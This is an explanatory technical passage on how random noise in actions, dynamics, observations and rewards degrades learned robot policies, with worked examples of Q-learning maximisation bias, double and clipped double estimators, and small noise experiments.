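# How random noise degrades learned robot policies, and what value-estimation errors contribute

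## What noise, brittleness and value estimates mean for a learned robot policy

In reinforcement learning, a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Roboticists use it to produce controllers for walking, driving, grasping and navigation. The result is a *policy*, a rule that maps what the robot observes to its next action, usually in the form of a neural network. Most of the training takes place in simulators. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, note that research still concentrates on simulated environments with deterministic dynamics, where the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Real robots have noisy sensors and imprecise motors, and learned policies often do worse as such randomness grows.

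Some of that loss is expected, because noise makes the task harder for any policy. The cause of the rest is an open question. One proposed explanation is that noise leads the learning procedure to overestimate how good some actions are, so the robot chooses them over better ones. Testing this explanation requires knowing what the learner estimates, where the noise enters, and how much of the loss a better policy could have avoided.

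### Rewards, returns and value estimates

A wheeled robot must cross a ravine to reach a charging dock. At each time step it is in some *state* s (here, its position), takes an *action* a (say, rolling forward one length), receives a *reward* r and arrives in a new state s′. The probability of each new state, written P(s′ | s, a), depends only on the current state and action. A problem of this form is called a *Markov decision process*. The robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching the dock, minus 0.01 for every step. It can cross a narrow bridge in 10 steps or take a safe detour in 20.

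The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode (one attempt from start to finish). If nothing goes wrong, the return is 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 for the bridge and 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 for the detour. Most algorithms also discount later rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ for some γ slightly below 1. The example omits discounting (γ = 1) to keep the arithmetic simple.

A *Q-value* is the expected return from taking an action a in a state s and then following a policy π. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) writes it as Q_π(s, a) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + … | s, a, π], where E is the average over everything random. At the fork, the bridge has a Q-value of 0.90 and the detour has one of 0.80, so a robot that knew both values would only have to pick the larger.

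The robot starts without these numbers and has to estimate them from experience. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, does so with one correction after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The first two terms in the bracket, r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′), form the *target*, which is the reward just received plus the largest estimate among the actions available in the new state. The step size α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the target. Suppose all estimates start at zero and α = 1. The first time the robot rolls off the last plank onto the dock, it receives 1 − 0.01, and the estimate for that last step becomes 0.99. On the next crossing, the estimate for the step before it becomes −0.01 + 0.99 = 0.98. Further crossings update the earlier steps in the same way, until the estimate at the fork reaches 0.90.

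Updating one estimate towards a target that contains another estimate is called *bootstrapping*. It lets the robot learn from every step without waiting for the end of the episode, but an error in the estimate at one plank spreads to the estimates for the planks before it. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) notes that the targets in Q-learning depend on the network being trained to match them, whereas in supervised learning they are fixed before training begins.

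Three algorithms recur in experiments on noise, and they use value estimates differently. The deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network, keeps the maximum in the target, and normally takes the action with the highest estimate. Soft actor-critic (SAC), as Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues describe it in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), trains a *critic*, a network that estimates Q-values. The critic's training targets use an action drawn from the current policy. SAC shifts the policy towards actions with high estimated values, with a bonus for keeping the choice of action random. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), estimates only V(s), the expected return from a state, and makes an action more or less probable depending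 on whether it turned out better or worse than that estimate.

PPO takes no maximum over Q-values, so it avoids the supposed route from noise to overestimation, in which a maximum tends to favour estimates that are too high. SAC has no explicit maximum either, but it trains its policy network to choose actions the critic rates highly, which has much the same effect. PPO's estimates can still be wrong because it bootstraps, using V to estimate the return beyond the end of an unfinished stretch of experience. If noise damaged PPO about as badly as it damaged DQN and SAC on the same task, that would count against the maximum as the main cause of the damage.

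### Where noise enters

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than sixty simulated tasks for testing policies under disturbance, describes each step as a sequence of events. The environment produces the true state and reward, and a disturbance may alter either before it reaches the robot. The policy picks an action based on the state it receives, another disturbance may alter that action on its way to the motors, and the environment, which may itself behave randomly, moves to its next state. Noise can therefore enter through the observations, the actions, the dynamics or the reward. The noise is usually Gaussian, and its standard deviation σ serves as the noise level.

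*Action noise* is random error in the commands that the policy sends. Bordne and Biedenkapp show that it amounts to a new decision process with different transition probabilities:

P′(s′ | s, a) = ∫ P(s′ | s, ã) ρ(ã | a) dã

Here a is the command, ã the movement the motors carry out, and ρ(ã | a) the probability density of that movement given the command. The integral averages the outcomes of all possible movements. If one forward command in twenty on the bridge sends the robot sideways over the edge, then under P′ "forward" leads to the next plank with probability 0.95 and into the ravine with probability 0.05. The robot still observes its exact position, Q-learning applies unchanged, and the best policy still needs only the current state. The noise changes only the values and perhaps the best route.

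*Dynamics noise* is randomness in how the robot or its surroundings move, such as gusts of wind or slipping wheels. Perfect motors on icy planks that throw the robot off one step in twenty would give the same P′ as action noise with that effect, and the learner could not tell the two apart. However, action noise can only produce movements that some command could have produced, whereas a gust can push a robot in ways that its motors never could. Randomness from step to step also differs from a lasting change of conditions. In an example from Gu and colleagues, the length of a simulated torso changes from 0.3 to 0.5. The robot then has a different body, and a policy that fails on it fails because of this mismatch. Mismatches of this kind also contribute to the sim-to-real gap, the difference between performance in simulation and on the physical machine.

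*Observation noise* is random error in what the policy sees. It changes the problem more deeply because it hides the true state. If the plank is 30 centimetres wide and the error in the robot's measured sideways position has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, a reading of "5 centimetres left of centre" may come from a robot in the middle or from one about to fall. These need different corrections, so no rule that uses a single reading can be right every time. The problem becomes a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which the best policy uses past readings and actions to weigh the possible true states. Memory helps because averaging four independent readings, taken while standing still, halves the typical error, though standing still uses up steps. Mnih and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem without added noise. A single Atari screen does not show the full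 state of the game, so they gave their network the last four frames.

Action noise and observation noise both make the same policy earn different returns from one run to the next, but only observation noise takes away information the robot needs to choose an action. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) describes the two as acting similarly, which is only loosely true.

*Reward noise* is random error in the reward signal used for training. If the error averages zero whatever the robot does, it does not change any policy's expected return, so the best policy stays the best. Any lasting harm must then come from its effect on learning, and Flageat and colleagues warn that such noise may lead to suboptimal policies. An ordinary trained policy does not take the reward as an input, so reward noise after training can make the robot's score noisier without changing its behaviour.

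Noise levels cannot be compared directly across these types. Bordne and Biedenkapp note that action noise passes through the dynamics before it reaches the next state, so its effective size can differ greatly from the nominal σ. A heavy arm, for example, averages out a jittery command. The term "action noise" also covers different kinds of disturbance. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, distinguish a disturbance that occasionally replaces the chosen action from one that adds a perturbation to it. They let an adversary choose the disturbance, so their setting is a worst case. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses a uniformly random action as the replacement. A 10% chance of a random action is therefore not equivalent to a Gaussian error with σ = 0.1.

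### Noise in training and noise met afterwards

The same disturbance can also have different roles depending on when the robot encounters it. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) distinguish changes between training and deployment from changes during ongoing interaction, and argue that any claim of robustness should specify which part of the interaction changed and when. For noise, the important distinction is between *training noise*, which is present while the robot learns, and *test noise*, which is present when the finished policy is evaluated. Flageat and colleagues apply the same distribution of noise in training and evaluation, while *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* measures returns under perturbations absent from training.

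A robot that meets slippery planks only after training has trained on clean experience, but it has had no chance to find out that the detour is better when the planks are slippery. Training on slippery planks gives it that chance, but it must then learn from experience in which a good decision sometimes ends with a fall into the ravine.

Bordne and Biedenkapp distinguish the robustness of a deployed controller, which should remain stable or safe under disturbance, from *learning robustness*, an algorithm's ability to learn the task from noisy samples. If the robot learned to cross the bridge on dry planks but falls when they are wet, its policy is not robust, even though the algorithm learned the task. A robot that trains on wet planks and never settles on a route to the dock lacks a usable policy because the algorithm failed to learn one.

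A poor score with noise in both training and testing could mean either. Testing the policy again without noise helps to tell them apart, but the result can mislead. A robot that learned to take the detour on wet planks will still take it on dry ones, returning 0.80 where 0.90 was possible. That shortfall comes from a precaution that was sensible in training, not from failed learning.

### Brittleness

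Suppose each step on the bridge now has a 5% chance of a fall that ends the episode, while the detour stays safe. The chance of surviving all ten steps is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Since some attempts end early, the robot takes 8.0 steps on average, for a total step penalty of 0.08. The bridge's value is therefore about 0.60 − 0.08 = 0.52, down from 0.90.

A policy that keeps to the bridge has lost 0.38. Not all of this counts against it. The best possible policy at this noise level takes the detour and gets 0.80, so even perfect judgement would have lost 0.10 compared with the dry bridge. The remaining 0.28 is *brittleness*: the loss of performance under noise beyond what the best possible policy would lose at the same noise level. In symbols, let J(π, σ) be the mean return of policy π at noise level σ, and J*(σ) the highest mean return that any policy could reach with the same sensors. Then

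brittleness = [ J(π, 0) − J(π, σ) ] − [ J*(0) − J*(σ) ]

which here gives 0.38 − 0.10 = 0.28. For an algorithm that trains under noise, J(π, σ) stands for the return of whatever policy it learned at that level, and J(π, 0) for that of the policy it learned without noise.

With a 1% chance of falling at each step, the same policy earns about 0.81 by crossing the bridge, which is still slightly better than taking the detour. The robot has lost 0.09 to noise, but its brittleness is zero because no better option was available. The two routes are equally good when the chance of falling is about 1.1%, and crossing the bridge is a mistake only above that. A graph showing that performance falls as noise rises is therefore not evidence of brittleness unless it also shows how well the best policy could have done under the same noise.

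A policy that always takes the detour has a brittleness of −0.10, because it loses nothing when the planks get wet but already gave up that much on dry planks. Brittleness therefore has to be read together with the noise-free score. It is also based on mean returns, which do not show the spread between runs. Flageat and colleagues object to reporting only the mean and propose adding the median distance of the returns from their own median. That would not help here, because about 60% of the attempts on the bridge return exactly 0.90. The median is therefore 0.90 and the median distance from it is zero, even though the robot falls into the ravine in about 40% of attempts. Those falls do lower the mean.

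A harder problem is that nobody knows J*(σ) outside toy problems. Bordne and Biedenkapp, who accept that noise lowers the score any method can attain, use a practical substitute. For each task and noise level, they score every method on a scale where 0 is the score of a robot acting at random and 1 is the mean score of the best configuration they tried. This makes methods comparable when noise has narrowed the range of possible scores. But the scale measures each method against the best one tried, so if all of them kept to the bridge, all would score close to 1 and the missing 0.28 would not show.

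The size of the brittleness does not identify its cause either. One robot may have trained on dry planks and take the bridge because it values it at 0.90, which was correct in training. Another may have trained on wet planks and still value the bridge above 0.80 when it is worth 0.52. A third may value the bridge about correctly but rate the detour too low because it never completed the detour in training. All three lose the same 0.28, but only the second overestimated its chosen route under the conditions in which it trained. Identifying it requires comparing the values that the critic assigned during training with the returns that the policy then obtained under the same noise.

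## Why noise makes estimated values too high

A robot that trains on wet planks experiences the falls that make the bridge a bad choice. If it still rates the bridge above the detour, its estimate of the bridge's value is too high. The usual explanation is *maximisation bias*, which comes from the maximum in the Q-learning target. When several estimates contain random errors, the largest estimate tends to be one whose error is positive. The maximum is therefore too high on average, even if the errors in each estimate average zero.

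### The largest of several noisy estimates

Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is −1 only when both errors are negative, which happens a quarter of the time, and +1 otherwise. It therefore averages 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, although both actions are worth 0.

The general argument takes two lines. Let Q̂(a) be an estimate whose average is the true value Q(a). Whatever the errors turn out to be, the largest estimate is at least as large as the estimate for any particular action a, so its average is at least Q(a). Since this holds for every action, it holds for the best one:

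E[ max_a Q̂(a) ] ≥ max_a Q(a)

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (Omura, Ota and colleagues, 2025) applies to the Q-learning target. The inequality doesn't require the errors to be independent or to follow a particular distribution. Its two sides are equal only if a truly best action always has the highest estimate. Van Hasselt pointed out in *Double Q-learning* (2010) that economists know a related effect in auctions as the winner's curse, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

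The size of the bias depends on the errors and on how close the actions are in value. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated it for n actions of equal value with independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. On average, n random points divide an interval into n + 1 equal gaps, so the largest error lies n/(n+1) of the way from −ε to ε, at ε(n−1)/(n+1). The target multiplies the next state's value by γ, which gives

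bias of the target = γε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

Without discounting, the bias is largest when all actions have equal true values, at ε/3 for two actions and 0.6ε for four. If the best action's true value exceeds the next best by more than 2ε, the error ranges do not overlap and the bias is zero. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected little bias in board games, where few moves are good, and nearly the maximum in fine-grained navigation, where many small movements lead to places of about equal value.

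Van Hasselt and colleagues later proved a lower bound that holds for errors of any origin. They assume a state in which all m actions (at least two) have the same true value V, the errors add up to zero across the actions, and the mean squared error is some C greater than zero. Then

max_a Q̂(a) ≥ V + √( C/(m − 1) )

Errors of +1, +1, +1 and −3 satisfy the conditions with C = 3. The bound is then 1, which equals the error of the maximum, so no stronger bound is possible. The bound shrinks as m grows because one very low estimate can balance many slightly high ones, but with independent errors the typical bias grows with the number of actions. The theorem bounds the error of the ordinary maximum, although it comes from the paper that introduced Double DQN, a corrected version of DQN. The corresponding lower bound for double Q-learning is zero.

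The errors in this theorem need not be random. Van Hasselt and colleagues showed this with ten actions that had identical true values. They fitted a polynomial for each action to noise-free samples, leaving out different sample points each time. The highest of the ten curves lay above the true value almost everywhere. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) likewise notes dramatic overestimation in benchmarks that are nearly deterministic. To attribute overestimation in a noisy task to the noise, an experiment therefore has to show that there was less overestimation without it.

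### From noisy surroundings to noisy estimates

Thrun and Schwartz's ε is an error in the estimate, whereas σ is the noise level in the robot's surroundings. The step size α affects how much of that noise reaches the estimate.

Take an action that ends the episode and pays a reward with a random error of standard deviation σ, independent from one attempt to the next. The target is then just the reward x, and each update replaces the estimate Q by (1 − α)Q + αx. If v is the variance of the estimate after many updates, another update must leave it unchanged:

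v = (1 − α)²v + α²σ², so the standard deviation is √v = σ√( α/(2 − α) )

Auburn University course notes on control limits use the same weighted average and also assume independent observations. With α = 0.1, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.23σ, the same as for a plain average of the last 19 rewards. It stays at that level even after a million attempts, because each new reward reduces the weight of the earlier ones.

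A shrinking step size averages out the noise over time. If α is 1/N at the Nth attempt, the estimate is the average of all N rewards, and its standard deviation is σ/√N. The bias also shrinks, but slowly. *ADDQ* (Döring, Wille and colleagues, 2025) analyses a state that leads to k equally good actions with Gaussian rewards, and proves that after N attempts per action the bias is at least γσ√(ln k) / √(πN ln 2). Halving this bound takes four times as many attempts. Q-learning in a table with suitably shrinking steps does eventually reach the correct values, so in that setting the bias does harm only if training stops too early.

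With a constant step size α, some bias can remain permanently. *Prelimit Coupling and Steady-State Convergence of Constant-stepsize Nonsmooth Contractive SA* (2024) shows that Q-learning's lasting bias is in general of order √α, the same rate at which the standard deviation above shrinks. If the task has only one optimal policy and the samples are independent, the bias falls much faster as α decreases, because small errors seldom make a worse action look better than the best one. Averaging successive estimates does not remove this bias because, according to *Constant Stepsize Q-learning* (2024), they oscillate around a mean that is itself wrong. Step size also matters with neural networks. In *An Investigation Into the Effect of the Learning Rate on Overestimation Bias* (2021), Chen, Schomaker and Wiering found overestimation in mazes at high learning rates but not at low ones.

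Van Hasselt notes that noise in the dynamics has the same effect as noise in the reward, because the target depends on where the robot lands. Suppose a step on the wet bridge leads to a plank worth 0.90 with probability 0.95 and into the ravine, worth 0, with probability 0.05. The target then has a standard deviation of 0.90 × √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 0.20, even though the reward has no noise.

### A quiet route and a noisy route

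A robot must choose between two routes. The quiet route is worth exactly 10. The noisy route leads to rough ground, which the robot can cross in four ways. Each way has a true value of 9.5, but its reward has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. There is no discounting and reaching the rough ground gives no reward, so the robot's estimate for the noisy route moves towards the largest of its four estimates for the ways across.

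With α = 0.1, each of those estimates has a standard deviation of 0.23σ. The largest of four independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.03, so the bias is about 0.24σ.

| Noise level σ | Standard deviation of each estimate | Bias of the maximum | Apparent value of the noisy route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.50 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 9.74 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 9.97 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 10.21 |

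Above σ ≈ 2.1, the noisy route has the higher estimated value on average, and a robot that takes it loses 0.5 per episode. The quiet route is still available and worth 10, so the whole loss is brittleness. If the robot acted on these averages, its performance would stay flat up to σ ≈ 2.1 and then drop suddenly. But actual estimates fluctuate, and at σ = 2 the average gap is only 0.03, so the noisy route will often have the higher estimate by chance before that point. In a task with many forks and different gaps, the decline would look gradual.

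More visits to the rough ground do not remove the error. Each crossing corrects the estimate for the way the robot took, but the estimate at the fork keeps moving towards the largest of the four estimates. Deliberate optimism about untried actions, a common method of exploration, differs from maximisation bias because it wears off as the robot tries them. The figure of 0.24σ assumes that the robot tries all four ways equally often. A robot that mostly takes the highest-rated way corrects its overestimates sooner than its underestimates, and van Hasselt notes that this can reduce the bias.

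The robot chooses wrongly here because the bias affects only one route. If the quiet route also looked 0.71 better than it was, the robot would compare 10.71 with 10.21 and choose correctly. Van Hasselt and colleagues and Döring and colleagues both point out that raising all values by the same amount does not change which action is chosen. A large average overestimation can therefore be harmless, while a small one can reverse a decision if it differs between two actions of similar value.

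### How the bias accumulates

The fork involves one biased step. In a longer task, bootstrapping passes the bias backwards. Suppose that taking the maximum adds a bias b at every state, and that the estimates there are already too high by an amount e. The maximum at the next state is then too high by e + b, and the target by γ(e + b). The estimates settle when

e = γ(e + b), so e = γb/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 the total is 9b, and with γ = 0.99 it is 99b. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) show in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* that, in general, a value estimate differs from the expected return by the discounted sum of the errors left over at all later steps. The simple formula assumes the task never ends and b is the same everywhere. Episodes that end have fewer terms to add, and b is close to zero wherever one action is clearly best.

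Even a constant b can favour one route over another when their lengths differ. Without discounting, and with no maximum to take at the dock, the 10-step bridge would gain 9b and the 20-step detour 19b. The detour's extra 10b would outweigh the dry bridge's true lead of 0.10 once b exceeded 0.01. However, this calculation assumes that every step offers several equally good moves. On a narrow bridge, sideways moves end in the ravine, so moving forward is far better than the alternatives and the maximum adds almost nothing. Maximisation bias is therefore a poor explanation for a robot that keeps to a narrow wet bridge. It could be a better explanation on a wide, icy bridge with many equally good lines across it.

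Thrun and Schwartz studied how such errors affect a robot that receives a reward of 1 at its goal and nothing on the way. Only discounting then gives a move towards the goal a higher value than a move that gains no ground. With γ = 0.98, one step of progress changes the value by about 0.006 when the robot is sixty steps from the goal. They calculated that, for five actions and a path of that length, learning should fail once ε exceeds about 0.0094, less than 1% of the goal reward, even if the robot has already learned the rest of the path correctly. When they simulated a robot with five movements that had to steer around an obstacle, learning failed completely at γ = 0.98.

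Noise can therefore easily reverse the ranking of actions whose values differ only slightly. How much reward the robot loses depends on how often it repeats the mistake. One sideways step loses 0.006, but a robot that prefers the sideways step every time never reaches the goal and loses the entire reward.

### Critics without an explicit maximum

Methods such as SAC are less exposed to this bias because their targets don't take a maximum. Omura and colleagues showed the difference in a small task by adding zero-mean Gaussian noise to the Q-values whenever they computed a target. The estimates settled above the optimal values when the target used a maximum, but the noise had very little effect when the target used an average over the policy's actions.

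Overestimation can still arise through the policy, because the critic rates some actions highly due to error. Fujimoto and colleagues prove this for deterministic policies. They compare two small policy updates, the first following the critic and the second following the true values. The critic rates the first updated policy at least as highly as the second, but the first policy's true value is at most as high as the second's. If the critic does not undervalue the second policy on average, it must therefore overvalue the first.

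The two results are compatible because Omura and colleagues added the noise to the targets, which left no lasting error for their policy to move towards. A neural network's errors can persist over many updates, which gives the policy time to move towards them. Environmental noise should therefore damage such methods more when it leaves lasting errors in the critic than when it only makes individual targets vary.

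### Double estimators and the minimum of two critics

Q-learning uses the same estimates to select the best action and to value it, so a lucky error counts twice. Van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two tables and trains them on separate experience. To update table A, the robot finds the action with the highest value in A but takes that action's value from B:

target for A = r + γQ_B(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the largest Q_A(s′, a)

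The error in B's estimate of a* is independent of the error that made a* look good in A, so B gives the action's true value on average. In the two-route example, the four ways across are equally good, so the noisy route then looks worth 9.5 at any noise level, and the robot takes the quiet one.

If the actions differ in value, the double estimator underestimates the value of the best one, because table A sometimes selects an inferior action and table B then correctly gives it a lower value. Suppose there are two ways across, worth 10 and 9, with σ = 3 and α = 0.1 as before. Table A selects the worse one about 15% of the time, so the double estimate averages 9.85. The ordinary maximum averages 10.08, which is closer to the true value of 10. The double estimator would therefore rank a noisy route worth 10 below a quiet one worth 9.9. Döring and colleagues describe a task with two noisy sides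 in which Q-learning overrates one side and double Q-learning underrates the other, so both can fail at the same settings.

Choosing an action and estimating its value are also less separate in deep networks. Double DQN chooses the action with the current network and estimates its value with the target network, which is a periodically updated copy of the current one. The two networks therefore share many errors, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN as only a partial remedy.

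Fujimoto and colleagues use a stronger correction in their algorithm TD3, which trains two critics and puts the smaller of their values in the target. They call this *clipped double Q-learning*. For a single action, the smaller of two independent normal errors with standard deviation s averages 0.56s below zero, which offsets some of the upward bias. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, derived the bias for a related method that takes the minimum of N estimates for each action, then the maximum over actions. With four equally good actions and errors uniform on [−ε, ε], their formula gives a bias of 0.60γε for one estimate, 0.19γε for two and −0.07γε for three. Splitting a fixed amount of data among more estimates also makes each one noisier.

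Fujimoto and colleagues accept the underestimation because a policy avoids actions with low estimates and so does not spread those errors. They add that the minimum favours states whose estimates vary little, which they expect to make policy updates safer. But the same preference can make the robot miss a better route. If the noisy route had only one way across, worth 10.3, two independent critics would value it at about 9.91 when σ = 3, and the robot would take the quiet route, valued at 10. Lan and colleagues argue that overestimation and underestimation can each help or hurt. Overestimation draws the robot into noisy regions, which is useful if those regions have high value and wasteful if they have low value.

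Taking the minimum also helps less when the critics make the same mistakes. In TD3, both critics learn from the same stored experience and the same targets, so a run of lucky rewards can raise both estimates at once. Two critics should therefore protect better against errors peculiar to one network than against noise in their shared data. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* also shows that, in Thrun and Schwartz's model, both double and clipped double Q-learning have several approximate fixed points (sets of values that further updates barely change), so training may settle on a wrong one.

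Some robots learn to minimise a cost, such as travel time or energy. Noise then makes the estimate too low, since the smallest of several noisy cost estimates tends to have a negative error and E[min Q̂] ≤ min E[Q̂]. For four routes that each cost 9.5, the lowest estimate would average about 8.79 at σ = 3. Underestimating a cost is also optimistic, so the cautious correction would take the *larger* of two critics' values. A critic that predicts a cost the policy does not try to reduce has no such selection effect.

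### Value errors with other causes

A critic's values can also be too high for reasons that have nothing to do with taking a maximum over noisy estimates. One is *value divergence*, in which each update raises the target for the next. Imagine a critic with a single adjustable number w, which values one state at w and the following state at 2w. The reward is always zero, so both values should be zero. If training keeps updating only the first state, each update changes w to

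w + α(γ·2w − w) = w[ 1 + α(2γ − 1) ]

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, w grows by 9.8% per update, so a starting value of 1 passes 11,000 after a hundred updates. The example has no noise and no choice of action. This growth requires bootstrapping, a critic whose values for different states move together, and training on states in proportions that the policy would not produce. Sutton and Barto call this combination the "deadly triad", a term Chen and colleagues cite.

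Estimates stored in a table cannot grow without limit like this. If no reward exceeds a positive number r_max and the estimates start at zero, no target can exceed r_max/(1 − γ), however noisy the task. Estimates far above that limit therefore suggest a problem with the network. In practice, the two errors are harder to separate, because network errors can also add to maximisation bias. With one type of network, Thrun and Schwartz often saw learned values exceed their targets by 10 or more in a task whose largest reward was 1, and they attributed this to overestimation.

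A critic can also be accurate for its training conditions but wrong for the conditions in which the robot is used. A Q-value is specific to one reward distribution and one set of transition probabilities, both of which appear in van Hasselt's equations for the optimal values. A critic trained in a clean simulator is like the robot that learned on dry planks. Its value of 0.90 for the bridge is correct in the simulator, but 0.38 too high once each step carries a 5% chance of a fall. Comparing the critic with simulated returns would reveal no error. A double estimator or a critic with unlimited clean data would also give 0.90. To learn the lower value, the critic needs data from wet planks, or from a simulator in which the robot slips as often as it does on wet planks.

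## Small experiments that raise the noise step by step

In a task with only a few states, researchers can calculate the correct value of every action with simple arithmetic. They can then raise the noise, measure how far the learner's estimates drift from the correct values, and check whether it still chooses good actions. They can't do this for a walking robot because they don't know the correct values. Small tasks are therefore the best place to test whether noise produces the errors that theory predicts, and whether those errors reduce the learner's reward.

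### Adding noise to the estimates

Omura and colleagues added noise to the Q-values in a small task with five states. The learner starts at s₀ and moves either to s₁, which gives a reward of 1, or to s₂, which gives 0.5. Its next move takes it to s₃ or s₄, where it receives a final reward and the episode ends. The discount factor γ is 0.9. All Q-values are stored in a table, and the added noise simulates the errors of a neural network.

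Omura and colleagues compared targets that use a maximum (the *Bellman optimality operator*) with targets that average over the policy's actions (the *Bellman operator*). Without noise, estimates based on the maximum reached the optimal values sooner, because the average can rise only after the policy has improved. With noise, the maximum led to overestimation that grew with σ. At σ = 0.3, this overestimation was smaller when the rewards at s₃ and s₄ were further apart.

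To show how much this gap matters, the table gives the average amount, calculated before discounting, by which the larger of two noisy estimates exceeds the better action's true value.

| Noise level σ | Actions of equal value | Values 0.5 apart | Values 1 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Doubling the noise doubles the bias when the actions are equally good, but multiplies it by about six when their values differ by 0.5. A noise level that has little effect at one decision point can therefore cause serious bias at another, and a modest increase in noise can create a bias where there was almost none.

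Omura and colleagues then combined the two targets. Their method starts with the maximum and steadily shifts weight towards the average during training. In the five-state task, its estimates rose quickly and ended with little bias. Higher noise still inflated the estimates early on, which the researchers regard as useful because it makes the learner try more actions.

Because this experiment added noise directly to the value estimates, it confirms that taking the maximum of noisy estimates leads to overestimation, but it doesn't show how much error a noisy environment would cause in those estimates. Omura and colleagues also tracked only the values, not how much reward the learner lost by acting on them.

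### Noisy rewards and wrong turns

Döring and colleagues varied the noise in the rewards of a form of *bandit problem*, in which a learner chooses among options, called arms, with random payoffs. The learner first goes left or right and then pulls one of the arms on that side. The ten arms on the left pay −0.1 on average and the five on the right pay +0.1, so going right is always correct. Döring and colleagues kept the standard deviation of the rewards at 1 on the right and set it to 2, 4, 6 and 8 in turn on the left.

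Q-learning overestimated the value of going left more as the noise on that side rose. With the noise fixed at 5, the overestimation also grew as the number of arms increased from 5 to 20. The learner could always earn the same average reward by going right, so it could have avoided any loss from going left.

The step size in this experiment shrinks with every visit, so the bias eventually fades. Applying Döring and colleagues' lower bound on the bias to their settings gives a rough idea of how long that takes. With γ = 0.9, the two sides differ in value by 0.18 at the start. The table shows how many times the learner must try each arm before the bound on the left side's bias drops below that difference, ignoring the smaller bias on the right.

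| Noise level σ on the left | Attempts per arm | Attempts on all ten arms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 106 | 1,060 |
| 4 | 423 | 4,230 |
| 6 | 952 | 9,520 |
| 8 | 1,692 | 16,920 |

With four times the noise, a learner needs sixteen times the experience. In one version of the experiment, random exploration fell to a tenth of all actions after 10,000 steps, well before a learner at σ = 8 could have gathered that much experience. This kind of noise delays the correct choice but doesn't rule it out. On a physical robot, the delay alone could make learning impractical.

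The same researchers also built a grid of sixteen cells. The learner starts in the top right corner. A goal in the bottom row gives a reward of 1, and a "fake goal" in the top left corner gives 0.65. The real goal is five moves away and the fake one is three moves away, so their discounted values at the start are about 0.66 and 0.53. In most cells, each move gives +0.05 or −0.05 with equal probability. In a region at the lower right, each move gives +2 or −2.1, which averages −0.05 but varies far more.

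Q-learning strongly overestimated the value of entering or staying in the noisy region, so it spent much of its training there. Double Q-learning, which applies a single correction everywhere, instead underestimated values near both the noisy region and the fake goal, and these errors also distorted its choice of moves.

Döring and colleagues' method, adaptive distributional double Q-learning (ADDQ), varies the correction by state and action. It learns the distribution of returns for each action and compares the variances of the actions within a state. The target draws mostly on double Q-learning when an action's variance is well above the state's average, and mostly on Q-learning when it is well below. ADDQ's errors in the grid were much smaller than those of either method. However, Döring and colleagues kept the noise in the grid fixed, so only their bandit experiment shows the effect of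 raising it.

Lan and colleagues kept the noise constant and varied the average reward, μ. In their task, going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left leads to a state with eight actions, each of which gives a reward of μ plus a random amount between −1 and +1. Overestimation always makes going left look better than it is. When μ was +0.1, going left was correct and Q-learning learned it fastest, while double Q-learning undervalued going left and settled on a worse policy. When μ was −0.1, all the methods learned to go right, which was correct, and double Q-learning learned it fastest. The results are averages over 5,000 runs, so luck in a few runs cannot explain the reversal.

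Errors in both directions also appear in a task with a single state. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with between 20 and 80 actions, where each action's rewards had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. After 10,000 updates, Q-learning's highest value estimate was above the correct value of 0, and double Q-learning's was below it. Both errors grew with the number of actions.

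The negative error is surprising, because a double estimator should have no bias among equally good actions if its two tables are independent. Li and colleagues attribute it to growing disagreement between the tables. The way the learner collects data probably contributes, because it usually takes the action with the highest combined value in tables A and B. If an action's value is too high in both tables, the learner takes it often and soon corrects them. If the value is too high in A but too low in B, the learner takes the action less often and the disagreement lasts. Table A then keeps selecting an action whose value in table B is too low.

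### Mountain Car

Lan and colleagues also tested increasing levels of noise in Mountain Car, a simple, standard task in which a car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up the hill and must rock back and forth to build enough speed to reach the top. The task has no road, traffic or camera, so its results are weak evidence about driving.

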